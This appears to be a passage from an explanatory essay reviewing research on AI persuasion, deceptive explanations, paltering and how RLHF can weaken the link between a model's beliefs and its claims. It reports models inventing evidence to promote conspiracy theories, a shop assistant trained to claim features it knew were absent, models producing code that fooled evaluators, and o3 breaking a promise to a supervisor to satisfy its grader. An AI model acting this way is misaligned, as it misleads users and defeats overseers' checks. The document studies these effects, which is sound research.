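The AI was not noticeably less accurate than the leaflets. A clinician checked 50 of the chatbot's more factual replies and found them all accurate. The trial therefore compares two well-informed sources, and it suggests that the AI's advantage over debaters does not extend to text that experts prepared in advance. The leaflets contained about 600 to 700 words, while the chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation in its usual style and 370 in the short one. The result fits the evidence that an AI persuades largely through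 the amount of information it gives, since a leaflet can provide a similar amount without any conversation.

A larger trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, reached a similar result with 7,368 Americans in October 2025. Talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised people's intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points and a daughter by 7.7, while a CDC brochure raised it by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The differences between the AI and the brochure could be due to chance. The AI was more likely to produce changes of more than 30 points, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the results. Another AI model with web search checked all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims and judged 0.4% medically inaccurate.

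An earlier American trial that Sehgal and colleagues discuss did find that a GPT-4 chatbot outperformed a CDC brochure. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, which may explain the difference.

None of the messages in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues increased the number of children whose parents reported vaccinating them within 45 days. But a chatbot did change what parents did in a Chinese trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, which randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents, to either two weeks' access to the chatbot or usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group.

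The Chinese parents in the comparison group received no special leaflet or advice, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot works better than an informed source. The chatbot may even have encouraged parents to consult experts, since 49.1% of those who had it spoke to a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the others.

### What the doctor's name adds

Most of these comparisons did not say who wrote the text, so doctors lost the advantage of being known as doctors. In an experiment with 1,496 people, Karinshak and colleagues told some participants that a message came from the CDC, a doctor or an AI, regardless of who had written it. People rated messages labelled as AI lower than messages labelled as the CDC's. Shekar and colleagues found that labelling an AI's answers "Doctor" increased people's trust in the high-accuracy answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

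In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, surgical patients said they would prefer a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI with more accurate information. The question was hypothetical, and they might choose differently if they expected the inaccuracy to harm them. PsyPost reports research in which people trusted human nurses more than AI, although whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered most. This would put a doctor at a disadvantage when the correct advice is surprising, such as when a patient who feels well has to take tablets every day.

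A patient can consult both a doctor and a chatbot. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who then consulted an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it. If the AI disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

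Dr. Alex was a chatbot playing a doctor, and the researchers measured people's impressions of him, not whose advice they would follow. The result still suggests that an AI can weaken a doctor's influence without convincing people that it is right. If a patient's doctor recommends tablets and a chatbot advises against them, she may conclude that nobody knows whether she should take them, and put off doing so.

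## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

A patient who gets opposite advice from a doctor and a chatbot would be safest if the correct advice were also the more convincing. Aristotle thought that the truth is more convincing when both sides argue equally well. Language models allow a better test of this than he had, because the same model can argue either side with equal fluency.

True claims may persuade better than false ones partly because they usually have more and better evidence behind them. Someone arguing that blood pressure tablets prevent strokes can cite large trials and explain how high pressure damages arteries. An opponent would soon have to rely on weak or invented evidence, which a listener who knows a little about the subject may recognise.

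But a listener can rarely check claims during a conversation, and an invented trial with 4,000 patients sounds the same to her as a real one. A liar can also invent whatever evidence would settle her worry, while an honest doctor has to use the trials that exist. In the contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

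These arguments differ on what should happen when persuaders are allowed to invent evidence. The truth's advantage should shrink if it comes from a better supply of evidence, but survive if it comes from listeners' ability to recognise falsehoods.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion with a quiz in which 888 Americans each answered ten questions with two possible answers. Some questions were trivia, such as whether Darwin's ship was called the *Beagle*. Some paired the right answer with a made-up one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks.

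Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers assigned the persuader at random to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders had the right answers, except to the forecasting questions, for which they had only the recent trend. The most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers earned £10 bonuses.

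Claude's instructions allowed it to lie, and it did. It told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class.

Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Most of Claude's 43-point gap has nothing to do with persuasion, because even a persuader who influenced nobody would show a large gap. If 70% of people get the answers right by themselves, 70% will give the answer this persuader was assigned when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, a gap of 40 points.

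To find Claude's effect, one has to subtract what people would have answered anyway. Let *a* be the percentage of correct answers in the group that worked alone, which was 70.2. Then

- the effect of arguing for right answers is 88.6 − *a* = 88.6 − 70.2 = 18.4 points;
- the effect of arguing for wrong answers is 45.7 − (100 − *a*) = 45.7 − 29.8 = 15.9 points.

The truth advantage is therefore 2.5 points, not 43. Even this figure is uncertain, because an error of one point in *a* changes it by two points, and because 70.2 isn't quite the right number to subtract. When the researchers measured whether people followed the persuader on the forecasts, they counted the answer that matched the recent trend as right, but when they measured accuracy they used what later happened, which matched the trend for only 14 of the 18 questions.

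Comparing accuracy with accuracy avoids this problem. The table shows how many points quiz takers gained or lost compared with people who worked alone. A second study included the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

| Persuader | Gain when arguing for right answers | Loss when arguing for wrong answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
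| Claude | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 |
| Claude, without the forecasts | About 14 | About 19 | About −5 |
| Claude, without the easiest questions | 15.3 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Human persuaders | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 |

The margin of error on Claude's truth advantage of −2.9 points is roughly six or seven points, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for either true or false claims. DeepSeek's figure is probably too large to be chance, but its quiz takers had little room to improve. People working alone got 75% of the answers right, so a persuader could raise their score by at most 25 points but lower it by as much as 75. Leaving out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right alone made Claude's truth advantage positive.

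Another way to allow for the unequal room for gains and losses is to calculate what share of the available answers changed. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that people would have got wrong alone (12.2 out of 29.8) and spoiled about 22% of those they would have got right (15.1 out of 70.2). By this measure the truth had a clear advantage, presumably because many people with the right answer knew it, while many with the wrong one were guessing. The accuracy of the whole group, though, depends on the percentage points gained and lost. With Claude arguing for the truth about half the time, quiz takers averaged about 69%, slightly worse than people who had no adviser.

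As the quiz went on, quiz takers followed Claude's false advice less often, by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points from the first question to the last. How often they followed its correct advice didn't reliably change. Nobody told them the answers until the end, so they seem to have learned without feedback, which participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mostly failed to do.

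The quiz may have made this easier. Anyone who knows that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon will notice when an adviser insists it was "Lassie Armstrong". Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. With human persuaders, the same experience made no difference.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

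Starting beliefs can also make false claims look more persuasive than they are. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and about half of its labels were wrong. Some participants also received a short explanation written by GPT-3. Participants could then change their ratings. The researchers had chosen the explanations partly for how closely they matched the headline, and had checked the facts and logic of each one. When they compared the honest and deceptive explanations afterwards, they found no significant differences in length, tone or reading level.

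Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it has the same weakness as the raw quiz figures. Deceptive explanations may change ratings more simply because they more often contradict what people already think, leaving more room for change.

Comparing wrong labels with and without an explanation gives better evidence, and it shows that explanations made wrong labels more convincing. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

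Readers could apparently judge to some extent whether a reason supported its conclusion, which requires no outside knowledge, even when they couldn't tell whether the reason was true. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points less when they would not have supported the label even if true. An example would be "these tablets don't prevent strokes, because many patients forget to take them".

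Researchers can also get the facts wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, included trivia as well as headlines. One of its printed examples lists the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and labels as "deceptive" the correct explanation that the box is bright orange for visibility.

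### People who had not made up their minds

The cleanest test uses listeners who start out unsure, so that their belief has about as much room to rise as to fall. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. They kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

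The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with extra training to remove its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The truth advantage was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −4.0 to 1.0, so any average advantage for the truth is probably small.

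The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made hardly any difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o gave him invented evidence, and by the end he was 99% confident.

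Participants in the first experiment also liked the misleading model better. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the model that argued against the theories, and said it gave them more new information and was less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest one reason is that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that promoted the theory was taking their side. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, so their trust made them no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

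The truth did have one advantage that doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that there might be something in it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely. Part of the difference may again arise because belief averaged 55 at the start, so it could fall further than it could rise. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. That seems unlikely to explain all of a twofold difference.

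### When the model may use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The last two columns show what share of its claims for the assigned side an automated fact-check rated false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief raised by | Belief lowered by | Truth advantage | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
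|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, may lie | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary, may lie | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction hardly affected the case against the theories, which had already contained few false claims. The case for them lost nearly two thirds of its effect, partly because the model sometimes changed sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory and had 64% of the effect that the ordinary model had when it could lie. On these figures, somewhat more than half of the loss came from weaker arguments, and the rest from changing sides.

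The comparison between versions is less reliable than the comparison within each one, because the researchers recruited people separately for each experiment. Participants averaged 59 years old in the first two experiments and 48 in the third. But the model's arguments against the theories worked about equally well in all three, so the groups were probably about equally easy to persuade.

The result supports the idea that true claims have an advantage because there is more evidence for them. When the model could make evidence up, the two sides were equally persuasive. When it had to use real evidence, the true side did better, although the listeners were no better at checking claims than before. But whoever writes the model's instructions decides whether to require real evidence, and someone who wants to mislead people will leave that requirement out.

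### Misleading people with true statements

Even when GPT-4o used almost entirely accurate claims, it raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Plato's cook did this to the jury of children, and the neighbour could do the same to the patient by telling her that the tablets make some people dizzy, that her latest reading was lower, and that the manufacturer earns billions from them. All three statements might be true, but she might have a stroke if she acted on them.

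Models that were free to lie also relied heavily on true statements. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were accurate in all three experiments. Costello and colleagues found that the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Accuracy wasn't assigned at random, and there may be more suggestive facts to support some theories than others. Still, the model could evidently promote a false theory without making many false claims.

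An argument can mislead by leaving something out. In an example from Yeo, Jin and colleagues' *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (2026), a model arguing for the sale of cultured meat cited a study to claim that it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82–87%, but didn't mention that such cuts are not yet technically feasible. The researchers sorted 3,360 deceptive arguments by AI models into eight strategies and tested these on 602 people. People who knew little about a topic shifted their opinions especially far when an argument distorted information or exploited uncertainty.

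Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. These readers often found the overall story plausible even when they distrusted some details. If this is typical, a listener who doubts a speaker's figures may still accept the conclusion.

Paltering also makes a fact-checker's work harder. A checker can mark an invented trial as false, but can't do the same to a list of true statements about dizziness and profits. The checker would have to supply what the speaker left out, which requires knowing the subject as well as looking up each claim.

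### Newer models and one that would not mislead

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave 1,272 people a conversation with one of four newer models. The models had their developers' normal safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

| Model | Belief raised by | Belief lowered by | Truth advantage | False claims, arguing for |
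|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 88.6% |

These models moved people further than GPT-4o had, in both directions, and their truth advantages average almost exactly zero. Gemini's positive figure is partly due to the 12% of conversations in which it didn't try to promote the theory. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no sign that models persuade more when they lie more. This is consistent with the British experiments, where telling a Llama model to fabricate information had a small effect.

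The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in some it refused. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was meant to convince.

The large truth advantage among people who talked to GPT-5.2 therefore came from the way OpenAI had built the model, not from people's own judgement. The other three developers' safeguards didn't protect people in this way, so a more capable model doesn't automatically provide that protection.

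### Corrections and public posts

Everyone assigned to hear the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The man who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory had the same kind of follow-up conversation, which did not weaken the effect of that case.

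So corrections removed the persuasive effect of false claims but not of true ones, which is an important advantage for the truth. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. People received the correction immediately, with a warning that they had probably heard false claims, and it came from a model that had access to exactly what the first one had said. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this.

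True claims also did better than false ones when Costello and colleagues asked people what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

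The case for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and each increase could be due to chance. Even when Costello and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, the case against a theory had about three times as much effect on willingness to post as the case for it.

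Private belief had moved about equally in both directions, so a difference in belief can't explain the gap. The gap was also just as large among people whose own belief had not moved the way the AI argued. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

That last finding suggests another interpretation, that people who post against a theory without having changed their minds may be choosing the respectable view rather than the one they think is true. With conspiracy theories, the respectable view is nearly always the true one. Where it is mistaken, the same caution might lead people to favour the falsehood.

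### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how sure the listeners were to begin with. Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage on questions where people were unsure, and Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure. But in the first conversations of Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants were about 90% confident in their answers. When the AI disagreed with them, it won 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. Someone who is sure of a correct answer often has a reason for it and can check what the adviser says against that reason.

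This can't be the whole explanation, because people who were confidently wrong had reasons too, and most of them changed their minds. The kind of question probably matters as well. Someone who hears why the water level falls when a rock goes overboard can follow the explanation and see that it is correct, but she can't work out by reasoning alone whether a secret government programme exists or whether a trial had 4,000 patients.

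Another result from Jones and colleagues supports this. In the first four rounds of their third experiment, among people who received no feedback, conversations succeeded 81% of the time when the AI's answer was true and 48% when it was false. When the AI gave only its answer, without reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. So the true answers were no more plausible by themselves, and had an advantage only when the AI explained them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it fits Danry and colleagues' finding that readers were less persuaded by reasons that didn't support the conclusion.

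Another part of the disagreement comes from the persuader's freedom to lie. Liu and colleagues, Jones and colleagues, and Costello and colleagues (in three of their four experiments) all allowed the AI to make things up. This removes the advantage that Aristotle probably thought true claims had, since he assumed that the false side would be harder to prove.

Human persuaders' own beliefs may also affect how well they persuade. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people arguing for a false answer succeeded on the last question 43% of the time if they had initially chosen that answer themselves, and 26% of the time if they had rejected it. The evidence for this pattern is only borderline, but the pattern conflicts with Socrates' argument in the *Phaedrus* that the best deceiver is someone who knows the truth. The patient's neighbour, who sincerely believes that the tablets are useless,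 might argue against them more convincingly than a dishonest doctor would.

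## How training for approval separates what a model says from what it holds true

A doctor who dishonestly argues against blood pressure tablets has to keep the truth in mind to steer her patient away from it. A neighbour who believes his own mistakes is still trying to tell the truth. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, argues that nobody can lie unless he thinks he knows the truth, because a lie has to replace the truth at some particular point. The bullshitter, by contrast, says whatever suits his purpose and hides from his listeners that he is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it.

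Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable only because of how it was made. The advice of the doctor who earns a fee for each prescription is counterfeit in this sense, even when it is correct. Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they know nothing about, but the doctor's example shows that knowledge doesn't prevent it.

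Frankfurt also thinks that bullshitting damages the speaker. A liar still has to attend to the facts, but someone who makes claims without attending to them may lose the habit of doing so. If language models were like people in this respect, training one to please its users would eventually damage what it holds true as well as what it says.

### Whether the charge applies to language models

In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is to produce text like a person's, whether or not that text is true. They call the indifference to truth in both cases "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the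 speaker's aims, and they are less confident that ChatGPT has one.

The first half of this argument proves little about whether a model's claims depend on the facts, since even a thermometer's reading depends on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) objects to the second half on the grounds that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproducing rather than for being right, yet they track the truth about many things. A model that has to predict how a medical textbook continues would presumably do better if it somehow represented which drugs lower blood pressure.

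There is evidence that models represent whether a statement is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises research in which Marks and Tegmark found that the difference between true and false statements corresponds roughly to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues made models more truthful by shifting their activity along such a direction, which therefore seems to affect what the models say. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models also give more consistent answers when researchers ask about the same fact in different ways.

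Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the concept of belief helps predict what a model does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, and asked for 16 responses to each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They used some of the responses to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other responses. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

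In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a philosopher replies that the Glasgow argument misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. But evidence that a model has beliefs answers only part of the charge that it bullshits. People who bullshit have beliefs too, but they lack a connection between those beliefs and what they say. Whether a language model has that connection probably depends on its post-training. Rewarding correct answers should strengthen the connection, but developers may weaken it if they reward answers that people like.

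### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure the connection. For each of a set of statements, they estimate the probability *p* that the model internally gives to its being true, and record whether the model asserts or denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average of *p* over the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average over those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it asserts. The ordinary correlation between belief and claim is r. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated.

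Suppose three chatbots have the same beliefs about four statements but talk differently to a patient who would like to stop taking her tablets:

| Statement | Internal probability | Honest | Pleasing | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tablets lower blood pressure | 0.9 | Asserts | Asserts | Denies |
| They lower the risk of a stroke | 0.8 | Asserts | Asserts | Denies |
| They never cause dizziness | 0.2 | Denies | Denies | Asserts |
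| You can stop once your readings are normal | 0.1 | Denies | Asserts | Asserts |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | 0.49 | −0.99 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The statements the pleasing chatbot asserts have an average probability of 0.6, and the one it denies has a probability of 0.2. The standard deviation of the probabilities is 0.354, so r = (0.6 − 0.2)/0.354 × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.49. The chatbot tells the patient only one thing it holds false, but that one statement raises its index to 0.51.

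The liar and the honest chatbot get the same index, as Frankfurt would expect, because both pay attention to the truth. The sign of the correlation distinguishes them. A low index doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that faithfully reports mistaken beliefs also scores near 0. A chatbot that asserted all four statements would be about as indifferent to the truth as a speaker can be, but it would have no index because the formula needs at least one denial.

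### What approval did to a shop assistant

Liang and colleagues used a simulated online shop to see how RLHF changes the connection between what a model says and what it holds true. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks which one has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the assistant's prompt listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or gave no information about the feature. When the cheapest product lacked the feature, an honest answer would disappoint a customer hoping for a bargain.

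The assistants were two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each tested before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model judged what each reply claimed. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the prompt contained | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
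|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In the middle row, the assistant had no information but usually claimed that the feature was there, which is persuasion without knowledge. In the bottom row, it had the correct information and usually contradicted it. The same training produced both behaviors, and satisfaction ratings rose.

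A customer who understood this would give the assistant's answers much less weight. Suppose she knows that the shop has listed the information and thinks there is a 50% chance that the product has the feature. A "yes" from the original Llama-3-8b should raise her confidence to 88% (87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 11.8)). After RLHF, a "yes" should raise it only to 59% (97.8 ÷ (97.8 + 67.9)).

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. After training, the association between the information in the prompt and what the model claimed, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, and the trained model often asserted that a product had a feature even when it assigned that claim a low internal probability. If these readings are right, the model kept most of its ability to tell what was true but stopped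 using it when making claims, so it did not suffer the damage that Frankfurt feared for people, at least not to the same degree.

RLHF also changed how the assistant misled people. Paltering became much more common. Its association with poor purchases nearly doubled in strength, making it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading talk the researchers examined.

The evidence about beliefs is weaker than the evidence about claims. The researchers inferred the model's belief from the probability it gave to the first word of its answer to a multiple-choice question. But that answer is also something the model says, so the same training could have changed it. The wording of a single question can also affect the answer. Smolin and Wilder found that the idea of a single underlying belief fits the behaviour of weaker models much less well than that of stronger ones, and both Llama models were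 small and already old in 2025. The experiment would be more informative with a recent model and several ways of asking.

The increase in false claims does not depend on any of this, because the researchers put the facts in the prompt. The finding's main limit is that the training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could unpack the product. Developers of commercial chatbots usually combine several kinds of reward, so probably not every model trained with RLHF shows an increase this large.

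Liang and colleagues also report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost complete indifference to truth. These figures are limited evidence because they come only from conversations about products with a known flaw, where the models' internal probabilities may have varied too little for their claims to vary with them. The correlations printed beside the indices are also about ten times too large to fit the index's formula.

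### Why approval follows truth only as far as the rater can check

Training can make a model dishonest even if nobody intends it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the facts can affect the reward only by affecting what human raters approve. If a rater can't tell a true reply from a false one, her rating reflects other qualities, such as how confident and complete the reply sounds, and the reward model learns to reward those qualities instead.

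Suppose a rater can check a reply with probability *c*. When she can, she approves it if it is true and rejects it if it is false. When she can't, she approves a true reply with probability *t* and a pleasing false one with probability *f*. The average rewards are then

- for the true reply, c + (1 − c)t;
- for the false reply, (1 − c)f.

Suppose raters can check a share c of replies, and that they approve the true ones and reject the false ones. Among the replies they can't check, they approve a share t of true ones and a share f of false ones. Telling the truth then gets more approval on average when c/(1 − c) is greater than f − t. If true and false replies sound equally good, even a little checking is enough. But if raters approve 60% of unchecked true replies and 90% of pleasing false ones, because the truth is often disappointing or complicated, training favours the truth only if they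 can check more than about 23% of replies.

| Question | Chance that the rater can check | Reward for the truth | Reward for a pleasing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The same raters, using the same standards, therefore train a model to be accurate on questions they can easily check and misleading on questions they can't, regardless of how hard the questions are for the model to answer. For example, a patient can easily check a chatbot's claim about which day of the week her appointment falls on, but not its claim that she can safely stop her tablets.

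The calculation also suggests why training for approval can lead a model to make claims when it doesn't know the answer. A rater who can't check may prefer a confident guess to "I don't know". In the shop, false assurances increased even when the assistant had no information for them to contradict.

Developers can raise *c* by employing raters who know the subject, giving raters more time, or letting them see how the advice turned out. Rewarding persuasion instead of approval would not help, because people can be persuaded without checking anything. In the British experiments, choosing replies for their persuasive effect made the replies somewhat less accurate.

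### A test with human evaluators, and its correction

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to show this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a small language model answered questions about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

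After RLHF, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but its correctness barely improved. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming task, the reward reflected the limits of human checking. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests. The trained model produced tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed an evaluator's first test. When the researchers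 rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded. The model answering the questions was given only the start of the story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough to find the answer. So it usually could not work out the right answer, and it could not earn a reward for being right. In the programming task, about a third of the problems were also cut short.

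Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (guessing would score 50%). When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full stories.

This correction greatly weakens the original claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the training was unlike anything a competent developer would choose. The two experiments fit the calculation above fairly well. Training produced arguments that sounded better when the grader had nothing to check them against, and better answers when the grader had the story.

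Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or retest the reward model made for the task. Their questions became easy to check once the grader had the whole story, so the improvement is little evidence about questions where no rater has the answer available. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback, but they think paid raters differ importantly from users. A patient who gives a thumbs-up to a reply about her tablets has probably checked it less than a doctor whom the developer pays to judge the same reply.

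### Learning what the grader rewards

A model could earn more reward by varying its policy with the question. If half the questions in the earlier example are easy and half are hard, always telling the truth earns an average reward of 0.78, and always pleasing the rater earns about 0.50. Telling the truth on easy questions and pleasing the rater on hard ones earns 0.87. A capable model is more likely to learn this mixed policy, because it requires detecting which answers the rater can check. Such a model would fit Frankfurt's qualification that the bullshitter does attend to facts when they affect whether he can get away with what he says.

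In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to follow their grader, the process that scores their work in training. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer's wishes whenever the two agree, so the researchers made them disagree. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences.

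The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

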